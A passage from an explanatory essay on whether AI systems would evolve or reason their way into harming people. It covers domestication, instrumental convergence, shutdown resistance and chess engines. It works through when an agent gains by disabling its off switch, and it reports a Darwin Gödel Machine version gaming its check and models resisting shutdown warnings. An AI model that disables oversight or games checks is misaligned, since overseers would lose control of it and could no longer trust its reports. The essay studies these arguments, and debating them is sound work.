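The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), reply that selection by customers is closer to domestication than to wild evolution. The Human Progress article *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* says the difference is who controls reproduction. People kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding, whereas most house cats choose their own mates and so are only partly domesticated. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that selection for usefulness is the opposite of selection for selfishness. On this view, people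 should expect an AI that flatters its users by confirming what they already believe, which can still do harm. Hendrycks also expects flattery, but he treats it as an early form of deception.

The dog comparison assumes that breeders can see the trait they are selecting. A dog's bite is obvious, but a customer may not notice that an AI's answer is false or that the AI only seems useful. Breeders also want different traits. Human Progress concedes that people bred some dogs for aggression towards other animals, and an army might want a far more dangerous kind of aggression from an AI. These objections show that domestication can have bad results, but not that AI systems have escaped domestication.

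Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. The dispute is about how close AI is to "going feral". In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call selection under human control a "breeder" scenario and open-ended selection an "ecosystem" scenario. They warn that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) holds that such AI is further off than they suggest.

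According to Stuff, Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely, but they think an AI could still escape from it. Their main reply to the domestication argument, reported in TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, is that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will favour systems that can evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Ofria's organisms are a small example, although his eventual success also shows that better controls can work. The reply is strongest for systems that already copy themselves, because selection for escape has very little to act on when an AI never makes copies without a person's help. Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

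*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested how a market can change AI agents. Each run had 20 agents that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved an arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged agents one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

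Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that charged agents for mistakes, and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the one that charged them for words. At the start, the average agent in the second market wrote 309 tokens a round and so lost 209 units, which would use up its opening balance of 1,000 within five rounds. Agents that didn't write out their working lasted longer, and their descendants carried instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents never learned the market's rules or saw their results, so they could not have planned this. In a third group, where agents disappeared at random, accuracy did not fall.

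The collapse in accuracy supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can produce bad traits nobody asked for, although the agents became useless rather than hostile. But the domestication argument would also predict this result, because the agents had adapted to a customer who rewarded short answers and never checked them.

### Who sets the score in the newest systems?

Researchers now use language models to produce the variations, which makes evolution much less random. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs the results through an automatic test, and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previously known method. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented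 the same year, applies the idea to an AI agent that writes software. The agent edits its own code, but not the language model inside it, and each new version that still works joins an archive of possible parents. The best agent's score on one set of programming problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

| System | What varies | Who sets the score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | The user, who writes the automatic test |
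| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's own code | The researchers, who choose the programming problems |
| Simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues | Agents' instructions | The researchers, who set the payments and fines |
| Self-rewarding language models | The model's behaviour | Partly the model, which judges its own answers |

The first three are forms of breeding. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* also classes the evolutionary methods in current AI development generally as breeding, because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. A score that people set can still fail, as it did with GenProg. When researchers scored Darwin Gödel Machine agents on whether they stopped falsely claiming to have used software tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

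Self-rewarding models, which judge their own answers, are harder to call domesticated. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes a judge whose standards drift over time from one whose standards are fixed but biased from the start. Either can steer later versions away from what people intended, and a self-rewarding model may pass its errors on to its successors. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) calls harmful changes of this kind "misevolution"; they may appear only as an agent modifies itself.

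Self-directed change can also be much faster than natural selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution mathematically. Ordinary selection is slow while a useful variant is rare, as in the example above, where the mutants needed 100 generations to reach 12 per cent. Evolution speeds up if systems can pass on what they have learned, and again if they can generate and choose their own variants, provided that they learn well. If the score used to judge variants is mistaken, a system would also move faster towards whatever that score rewards. The critics' test for domestication, whether people control reproduction, may therefore not show how safe such a system is, because people could still decide when to copy it while the system decided what counted as an improvement.

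## Why do critics say a designed AI would have no motive to turn on people?

A designed AI has no ancestors that competed for food, mates or processor time, so many critics conclude that it would have no reason to fight people. Their opponents reply that a machine could resist its makers without any inherited drive, because staying on would help it do almost any job.

In this dispute, a machine "wants" something if it tends to choose actions that bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, borrows the researcher Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which needs no emotions to hit its target.

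### The argument from motive

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, gave the argument a form that other critics have quoted. It has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means of reaching a goal.
2. The goal itself comes from somewhere else, so being clever does not make a system want any particular thing.
3. Some humans want to dominate others because natural selection, which is a competition, shaped the brains they reason with.
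4. An AI that people design does not go through that competition.
5. A designed AI could therefore be far cleverer than people without wanting to dominate them.

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book, Pinker illustrates the last step with the shmoos of an old American comic strip, clever creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. He finds the fear of an AI takeover about as sensible as fearing that jet planes, because they outfly eagles, will one day swoop down and seize cattle.

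The five steps show only that a clever machine with no wish to dominate is possible, which hardly anyone denies. It doesn't follow that engineers will build one. To argue that they will, Pinker relies on engineers' ordinary caution. He points out that they put safeguards into table saws and food processors, and says it would be bizarre if they left them out of robots. He also sees no reason why an AI would want to disable the safeguards.

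LeCun and Zador support the third step with evidence from animals. They write in Scientific American that elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet only the males fight for dominance, because only the strongest males mate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Female orangutans, also very intelligent, do not seek dominance either. LeCun and Zador conclude that the drive to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. This is a good argument against the view that intelligence alone produces ambition.

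Critics also say that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and they cite the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. But the rule is written in English, and a trained system may not reliably follow it.

Caplan bases his confidence on an AI's purpose rather than its history. In a comment for Vox, which Econlib quotes, he wrote that AI is like domesticated animals in that people design it to serve its creators' interests. An AI in North Korean hands would therefore be frightening only in the way a North Korean missile is. Scott Sumner, the economist who quoted him, was not reassured, because the threat of retaliation can deter a government but would not deter a lone extremist who wanted to rid the planet of people.

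Sumner's objection is about bad makers, whom Caplan had already allowed for. In his 2016 reply to Yudkowsky, Caplan found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerously "un-nice", but only because governments would deliberately make them that way. He was no more afraid of this than of the un-nice governments that already exist. Yet in the same reply he agreed, without qualification, that an AI built to make paperclips would try to gain resources and hide its real thoughts from its programmers, without hating anyone. If so, a well-meaning maker could produce a dangerous machine by giving it a careless goal. Caplan's main defence against that possibility is that he doubts AIs will quickly become far more capable than people.

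### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

Pinker's claim that goals come from outside intelligence is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses to argue for alarm. If the claim is right, intelligence alone would not make a machine want to look after people any more than it would make it want to dominate them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) argues that a highly intelligent AI would not necessarily decide that making paperclips is a silly aim and turn to art or human happiness, as people sometimes assume. It cites the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. On this view, greater intelligence would only help the machine make more paperclips.

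Some critics expect intelligence to bring good values with it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who told El País that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the view that killing everyone is wrong. This expectation conflicts with Pinker's argument that goals are separate from intelligence. If they are separate, an AI will care about people only if someone gives it that goal.

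The orthogonality thesis has limits, which Bostrom's phrase "more or less any" allows for. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes cases in which a particular goal would not survive in a particular environment. A simple example is a machine that can achieve its goal only by letting someone change that goal. Such cases count against the strong claim that any goal can go with any intelligence in any environment, but they give no reason to expect the new goal to be kinder than the old one.

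Both sides can therefore agree that intelligence does not produce a wish to dominate. They disagree about how often harming people would be a useful step towards something else. Torres gives the example of builders who destroy ant colonies to make room for a suburb, without hating ants. A comment under Caplan's post quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's reassurance that humans, though far cleverer than ants, leave most of them alone, apart from the few that invade their homes. The two examples are compatible, because ants do well wherever people have no use for the ground. On this comparison, the danger to people depends on how much of the ground a superhuman AI would use.

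### Why a machine might resist shutdown

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used economic theory to work out what any efficient goal-seeking system would do. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists the four drives he identified, which are to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Programmers do not have to add these drives, and Omohundro expected them even in a robot built only to play chess. Bostrom later restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis.

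*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online companion to the AI doom book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AIs to drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel.

This is a direct reply to LeCun and Zador, because it treats survival as a means and not as an instinct. A small calculation shows how it works. Suppose an agent has a month-long job that scores 100 points if it finishes and nothing if it does not. There is a 30 per cent chance that staff will switch it off before the end. The agent could disable the switch, which is certain to work but takes effort worth 5 points. The expected score of each choice is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they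 are:

- Leave the switch alone: 0.7 × 100 = 70
- Disable the switch: 100 − 5 = 95

An agent that picks the option worth more points disables the switch, which gains it 25 points. It doesn't need to fear death or dislike the staff to do this. In general, if *p* is the chance of shutdown, *V* the value of finishing and *c* what the agent loses by resisting, the agent gains by resisting whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *c*.

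Changing any one assumption can remove the gain:

| What changes | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 95 | Disable |
| The job takes an hour, so the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent | 99 | 95 | Leave alone |
| The designers subtract 40 points for tampering | 70 | 55 | Leave alone |
| The agent scores 100 even if staff switch it off | 100 | 95 | Leave alone |

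Russell's coffee errand, like the hour-long job, is a short task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* likewise observes that survival helps the coffee machine only until it has fetched the coffee. The worry is mainly about machines with broad goals that take years to pursue.

Two of the three remedies also depend on the stakes. If the job is worth 1,000 points instead of 100, the agent loses 10 points on average from a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, so giving up 5 to disable the switch is worthwhile again. The penalty of 40 also becomes too small, since tampering yields 955 points and leaving the switch alone yields 700. The penalty can fail even on the original job. If the designers notice tampering only half the time, the average penalty is 20, and the agent scores 75 by tampering and 70 by leaving the switch alone.

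Making an agent indifferent to shutdown works however valuable its task is, but an agent that gets full reward for being shut down has no reason to do any work if it can get someone to press the shutdown button. The philosopher Elliott Thornley therefore asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

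### Can anyone prove that most AIs would seek power?

The calculation shows that an agent could gain by resisting shutdown. It does not show how many agents would, or how far they would go. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help an agent to reach its goal, for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
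- They would probably pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The philosopher Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue money, but few rob banks and almost none try to take over the world. An argument for AI doom has to show that an AI would try to disempower humanity, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for weaker claims, such as that power would help an AI achieve its goals.

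Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt at a proof in 2021. They showed that if a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, is chosen at random, the best plan tends to lead to states that give the agent more power, meaning more ability to get good outcomes later. For example, an agent might be able to shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose any of three others. If all four outcomes are scored at random, each is equally likely to score highest, so staying on is the best plan in three cases out of four. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes open, it is the best plan in 99 cases out of 100.

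The mathematics is sound, but its assumptions differ greatly from conditions at a real AI company. Engineers do not pick objectives at random, and trained systems seldom find the best possible plan. Keeping options open is also a very mild form of power-seeking, which includes things like keeping some savings. Thorstad argues that neither this theorem nor later ones that build on it can support the claim about disempowering humanity.

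The strength of the tendency also matters. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines three levels of convergence for a random agent choosing between two actions. If a goal is convergent, the agent is at least as likely to take the action it favours as the other (weak convergence), more likely to take it (strict) or certain to take it (absolute). A strict tendency could be as slight as 51 to 49, so someone could prove that a goal is convergent without showing that any particular AI is likely to be dangerous.

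In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from random desires but reaches a more sceptical result. He asks which choices would be rational for a superintelligent agent, Sia, if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two actions with different expected results, infinitely many sets of desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. So if staying on and shutting down each led to a single certain outcome, nobody could say which Sia would prefer. Gallow does find three biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her present desires, and choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, new technology or self-improvement.

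Gallow's view and that of Turner's team are more alike than they look. In the toy case, the agent stays on because that leaves it three outcomes to choose from. Gallow's bias towards later choices also favours staying on, because a machine that is off usually has no later choices. Gallow accepts that the bias may coincide with survival in particular decisions, but he denies that the two are the same.

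Gallow also argues that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he is not likely to chase it, because he values his time more. If the only goal of Sia, his imagined superintelligence, were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources or improving her own mind would only delay the milk. Defenders of convergence reply that a superintelligence could get resources with far less effort than a person can. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about Sia's desires. His answer is only partly convincing, because delay is a drawback for any agent with a deadline, whatever the deadline is for, and a faster machine would lose less time.

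Philosophers have also questioned different parts of Bostrom's thesis. Gallow confirms that agents tend to preserve their desires, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. If so, a perfectly rational machine might let people retrain it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects that the thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether existing accounts of promotion can support the frightening version of the thesis.

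Random desires are a poor model of a machine that people have trained. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out an argument about trained systems from a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training could leave a system with any reward function that gives the best behaviour in the situations it has met, and that all of these functions are equally likely. The system then faces a new situation where it can shut down. For any reward function that favours shutting down, another can be made by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some other new state that the system can keep returning to. The altered function fits the training just as well, but it favours staying on if the system gives enough weight to future rewards. At most half of the reward functions therefore favour shutdown if there is one such state, and at most a tenth do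 if there are nine.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. He imagines someone who has never seen an albino snake and comes across a pet one left unattended. The person could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. It would be absurd to conclude that the chance of walking away is one in four, because the person has learned about theft in other situations. He argues that modern AI systems also apply what they have learned to new situations, so one that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

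Thorstad is right that the assumption is far too strong for a system with broad training. But systems may not always carry over the lesson their makers intended. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He replies that this was a very simple system, and that no known example comes close to the kind of error that would make an AI disempower humanity.

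The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think there is a substantial chance that AI will destroy humanity, but they concede much of this in a reply to critics in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They agree that a state can seek power without destroying its rivals, since it may place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere, and they say the strength of convergence arguments is still under investigation. But they add that states also hold back because they fear one another, and that humanity might be unable to do much damage to a vastly more powerful AI.

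Cappelen and colleagues then try to strengthen the argument by assuming more about an AI's circumstances. Companies might constantly destroy AIs and replace them with better ones, take what they produce, and frustrate most of their goals. An AI in that position would have more to gain from resisting than one that people treated well. The argument would depend on how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. Multiplied together, these probabilities need only lower the chance that AI turns out well by a few percentage points. That is enough to worry about if the outcome is extinction, but it is a much more modest claim than Bostrom's that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence.

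### Would a machine obey a request to stop?

The agent in the shutdown example faced only a chance of being switched off, and nobody had asked it to stop. Thorstad thinks this difference undermines another formal result, a theorem of Thornley's. Thornley assumes, among other conditions, that the agent does not mind tampering with its shutdown button for its own sake and cares only about what happens afterwards. He proves that such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed.

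Thorstad replies with a story about his dog. The dog picks up something foul on a walk and would rather eat it, but he drops it when Thorstad tells him to. The dog's preference changes once someone has asked. In the same way, an agent that would rather stay on might still prefer to shut down when people tell it to.

A request to stop can change an agent's choice in two ways. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will see disobedience as bad in itself. The request is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose people ask the agent with the 100-point job to stop. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they are mistaken and a 10 per cent chance that carrying on would cause a disaster, which it scores at minus 1,000. The expected score for carrying on is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. Shutting down scores zero, so the agent stops, even though it believes the people are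 probably wrong.

The reply could fail if the agent gives the disaster a score of zero, because it then expects 90 points from carrying on and the request makes almost no difference to it. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the danger could assume such an agent, but he says they must then show that an AI would care so little about people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He adds that a catastrophe would hinder many goals, so even a fairly selfish agent has a reason to avoid one. An AI that runs an online shop, for example, would lose all its customers. The paperclip machine is frightening partly because its goal is one of the few that a catastrophe would not hinder.

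Thorstad remarks that his dog does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a superhuman AI could hide its faults far better than a dog can. In tests, some current language models have kept working after a shutdown warning, although those tests involved no serious harm and clearer instructions removed most of the resistance to shutdown.

If the danger is smaller than people think, some safety measures may sacrifice too much performance. Thorstad's example is a method that Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have used to train simple agents. The agents learn to have no preference between a long run and a short one, so they have no reason to avoid shutdown. They choose the length of their run more or less at random and then do as well as they can in the time. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and two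 in a long run. An ordinary agent would learn to take the long run and collect both, while an indifferent one would average 1.5. If the long run offered a hundred coins, the indifferent agent would still choose the short one half the time. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and doubts that it is justified. That presumably depends on the machine, since a company might reject the loss for an agent that books flights but accept it for one that could do damage on a large scale.

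### Would a clever machine misread its instructions?

The critics' argument so far is that a designed machine would not want to harm people. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker makes a separate argument about machines that might harm people without wanting to. His examples include an AI that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, one that turns people into paperclips, and one that makes everybody happy by putting them on a dopamine drip.

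He thinks these stories are self-contradictory. The engineers would have to be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The machine would have to be clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. He says intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and choosing an action that balances conflicting goals.

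Critics argue persuasively that a superhuman AI would know that nobody who asks for paperclips wants to die for them. But an AI could understand what people want without being motivated to act on it, just as a debt collector understands that the debtor wants to be left alone and still pursues the debt. In the usual telling of the paperclip story, the machine understands what people want, but its goal doesn't take that into account.

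Pinker's argument about motive makes it hard for him to reject this reply. If goals are separate from intelligence, as he says, then intelligence alone will not make a machine want to do what its makers meant. An intelligent machine can skilfully weigh its goals against each other, but only the goals it has, so a machine that wants nothing except paperclips will give human lives no weight.

Language models have strengthened a better version of Pinker's argument. In the old examples, programmers must write a goal as a short formula, which then governs everything the machine does. Russell imagines an AI whose only goal is to cure cancer as fast as possible, and which gives tumours to every living person so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was already far from the best available, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that one aim,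 and then asked whether it would infect everyone. It replied that it would not, because its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Nobody had to list every forbidden method in advance. If people can give future systems instructions in ordinary language, and those systems act on the instructions as people mean them, the premise of the paperclip story no longer holds.

Thorstad's test is good evidence that the model understood the request. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do with real laboratories and a real chance of success, because a chatbot gives up nothing by describing a decent plan. Training can also go wrong without the system misreading any instructions. The agent that collected keys was never told to open chests. Its training rewarded behaviour that fitted two different goals, and it picked up some of each. Thorstad expects broader training to make such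 errors rarer and smaller, as it does in people.

Pinker supports his remark about testing with historical evidence. He says death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their twentieth-century peaks because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics and changed their designs. He also quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers do not talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", since that is what building a bridge means. But Russell has become one of the best-known scientists to warn about superhuman AI, so he evidently does not think AI engineering has reached that standard yet.

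The safety record is a good reason to expect that companies will fix the faults they find, but this reasoning depends on two conditions that a superhuman AI might not meet. Engineers can learn from an accident only if people survive it, and they can learn from a test only if the machine behaves the same way afterwards, as a bridge does. Thorstad, who is generally sceptical of AI doom, grants that a system hoping to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. Pinker answered in 2015 that AI improves so slowly that there would be plenty of time to learn from each small step, but this answer becomes weaker the faster AI improves.

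### What each side still has to show

Critics of AI doom argue convincingly that intelligence does not create a will to dominate, but they still need evidence that training gives a machine enough concern for people to outweigh its other goals. The shutdown example suggests why the amount of concern matters. A penalty for tampering that was large enough to prevent it on a 100-point job was too small on a 1,000-point one, so good behaviour on small tasks does not establish how a system would behave when it had much more to gain.

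Critics can fairly object that an AI's desires would not be random. Gallow sets this objection aside for the sake of argument, but he thinks it is reasonable to expect a machine trained for a task to want to do that task rather than something bizarre. This makes a machine obsessed with paperclips less likely, unless somebody trains it to make them. The objection is weaker against instrumental convergence, because the agent in the example had a reason to disable its switch only because it wanted to finish its task.

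People who fear designed AI have a harder case to make, because they need to show that machines would pursue their goals so single-mindedly that they would overrule everyone else. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a system can work towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. A thermostat moves a room towards a set temperature but does not try to acquire its own fuel supply. She imagines an AI that makes strategic plans and business forecasts to make Walmart profitable, but does not invent technology for controlling customers' brains, because it did not learn to behave that way. Buyers of AI may well prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by surprising means. Grace accepts that there is also commercial pressure for the opposite, since a system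 that finds its own route to a goal saves its owner work. Nobody has measured which pressure is stronger, or how single-minded a machine would have to be before it became dangerous.

The two sides also disagree about how accurately a machine must learn human values. Torres thinks 90 per cent might not be enough, because getting nine of the ten digits in a phone number right does not reach someone who is 90 per cent like the right person. Grace compares values with faces instead. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do, and their small errors still leave a recognisable face. She suggests that if AI learns values as well as it has learned faces, the result might be perfectly acceptable. Her comparison fits modern training better than the phone number does. But an image generator only has to produce a typical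 face, whereas an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan may settle on a very unusual one. What it has learned about human values is likely to be least accurate in unusual cases.

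## Why does a superhuman chess engine do nothing but play chess?

A chess engine plays better than any human and does nothing else, so critics of AI doom often cite it as a brilliant designed machine that harms nobody. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, notes that computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. How an engine chooses its moves explains why it does nothing outside the game.

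### How an engine chooses a move

Engines differ in their methods, but they all go through the same steps:

1. A position goes in: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and details such as whether either side may still castle.
2. The program searches legal continuations, meaning its own possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on.
3. An evaluation gives the positions it reaches a number for how good they are for the engine.
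4. The legal move with the best prospects comes out.

Stockfish, an open-source engine, relies on a very fast search. It used to score positions with a formula, handwritten by experts, that added up points for things like material, pawn structure and king safety. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on the scores that a moderately deep search had given to millions of positions. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), the network slowed the search from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million, but the engine still became stronger. The developers deleted the old formula in August 2023. It was about 250 points weaker than the network on Elo, the chess rating scale, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. A player with that lead can expect to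 score about 81 per cent of the points available in a match.

To see how the search works, suppose the two sides are level, the engine has three possible moves, and the opponent has three replies to each. Scores are in pawns, and higher scores are better for the engine.

| Engine's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | What the move is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring out a knight | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
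| Push a pawn | +0.1 | Not searched | Not searched | +0.1 at most |
| Take a pawn with the queen | −8.0 | Not searched | Not searched | −8.0 at most |

The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine, so each move is worth only its lowest score. Taking the pawn wins one point and looks best if the engine stops there, but one step later the opponent takes the queen, which is worth nine. The engine doesn't have to score every reply. Once it has found that the knight move guarantees +0.3, it can reject the pawn push as soon as it finds one reply that holds that move to +0.1. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, reduces the number of positions the engine scores from nine to five. This matters because the tree grows quickly. If each side always has 30 legal moves, looking six moves ahead without pruning means scoring 729 million positions.

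Each number in the table is a score for an arrangement of pieces. The computer, its power switch and the opponent's body are not pieces, so they don't affect any score. If someone reaches for the plug, the pieces don't move, so the scores stay the same and the engine still brings out the knight. A faster computer would only let the engine examine more arrangements of pieces. With unlimited computing power, it could search every line to the end of the game and play perfectly without ever considering the plug.

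AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, searches far fewer positions than Stockfish and does much more work on each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. For each position, its larger network gives every possible move a probability and estimates the game's result. These outputs guide the search towards moves the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves the search has seldom tried. AlphaZero averages the estimates along each branch, whereas Stockfish looks for the opponent's best reply. AlphaZero then plays the move it has explored most.

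AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a random network, and nobody taught it any strategy. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. Each game ended with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then moved the network's predicted results closer to the actual ones, and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. In a match against the 2016 champion version of Stockfish, which still used the hand-written formula, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

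### Design or specialisation?

Stockfish and AlphaZero work very differently, but four features confine them both:

1. Their possible actions are moves. AlphaZero's network can express 4,672 of them, one for each combination of 64 starting squares and 73 kinds of movement, and the program sets the probability of any illegal move to zero.
2. Their model of the world is a board.
3. Their objective is defined on positions. A won position is good whatever is happening in the room.
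4. Nothing off the board ever earned a reward. Even the opponent in AlphaZero's training was another copy of the program, so it could not learn to unsettle a nervous person.

People chose all four features, but the features don't depend on anyone designing how the engine plays. Suppose a programmer keeps the same task but evolves the engine, scoring each network by the games it wins. Every network still receives a board and outputs a move, and selection still depends only on results, so all four features survive.

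A household robot would need actions that move objects, a model of the world that includes people and power sockets, and an objective that covers the state of the house. It would have none of the chess engine's four features, although it would be as much a designed machine as Stockfish. The features therefore come from specialisation, and design contributes only by letting people choose to build something specialised.

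Limiting a system's actions is not enough to give it the other three features. If engineers emulated a grandmaster's brain and connected the copy only to a chessboard, it could only make chess moves. But it would still remember that computers can be switched off, and it might badly want to get out.

### Omohundro's chess-playing robot

Omohundro (2008) opened his paper on AI drives with the chess-playing robot, which he thought would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully. He presented the example at a conference just after a talk on military robots, whose speaker had suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines (Self-Aware Systems, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, 2009).

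*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), on Omohundro's website, gives a fuller version of the argument. A chess robot can't win games while unplugged, so it tries to keep its power on. If it expects its maker to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the maker, and its goal gives no negative weight to murder. This is instrumental convergence applied to chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic and was puzzled that very smart people kept disputing it.

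The logic is simple, but it depends on the robot being able to represent its own operation, predict what unplugging would do to it, count the loss of future games as bad, and act to prevent being unplugged. The word "robot" makes these abilities easy to take for granted.

| What the argument needs | Chess engine | Omohundro's robot |
|---|---|---|
| A model that includes the system itself | Has only a board | Can predict what happens if someone unplugs it |
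| A goal that covers future games | Scores positions in the current game | Loses value when it cannot play |
| Actions outside the game | Has only moves | Can interfere with the plug or its maker |

Adding a mechanical arm would not turn Stockfish into this robot. If separate software read the board through a camera and moved the pieces, Stockfish would still only receive positions and return moves. Omohundro's argument requires a single planner that controls the arm, has a model of the room that includes itself, and chooses actions by how much chess they lead to. Such a machine would face the same calculation as the agent with the month-long job. Its goal could be as narrow as Stockfish's, so a narrow goal doesn't explain why Stockfish is safe. A general-purpose language model comes much closer to having the necessary abilities when someone tells it to win at chess on a computer whose files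 it can edit.

Critics have attacked the argument in two ways. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, reads Omohundro as describing the kind of AI that already existed. On that reading, he was wrong about chess engines, which were already superhuman in 2008 and showed no such drives. This objection does not refute his argument as a warning about a machine that nobody had built.

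Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, objects that most AI programs are not agents and that Omohundro's analysis does not apply to every design. The first objection does not cover chess engines, which are agents. The second is correct, and a chess engine is a good example of a design the analysis does not fit. Özkural also suggests ways to keep more capable machines safe, such as withholding full autonomy or giving them goals that come to an end. He accepts that people could still program a foolish and harmful goal, so he and Omohundro disagree mainly about how hard it is to avoid such a goal.

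### How narrow is the skill?

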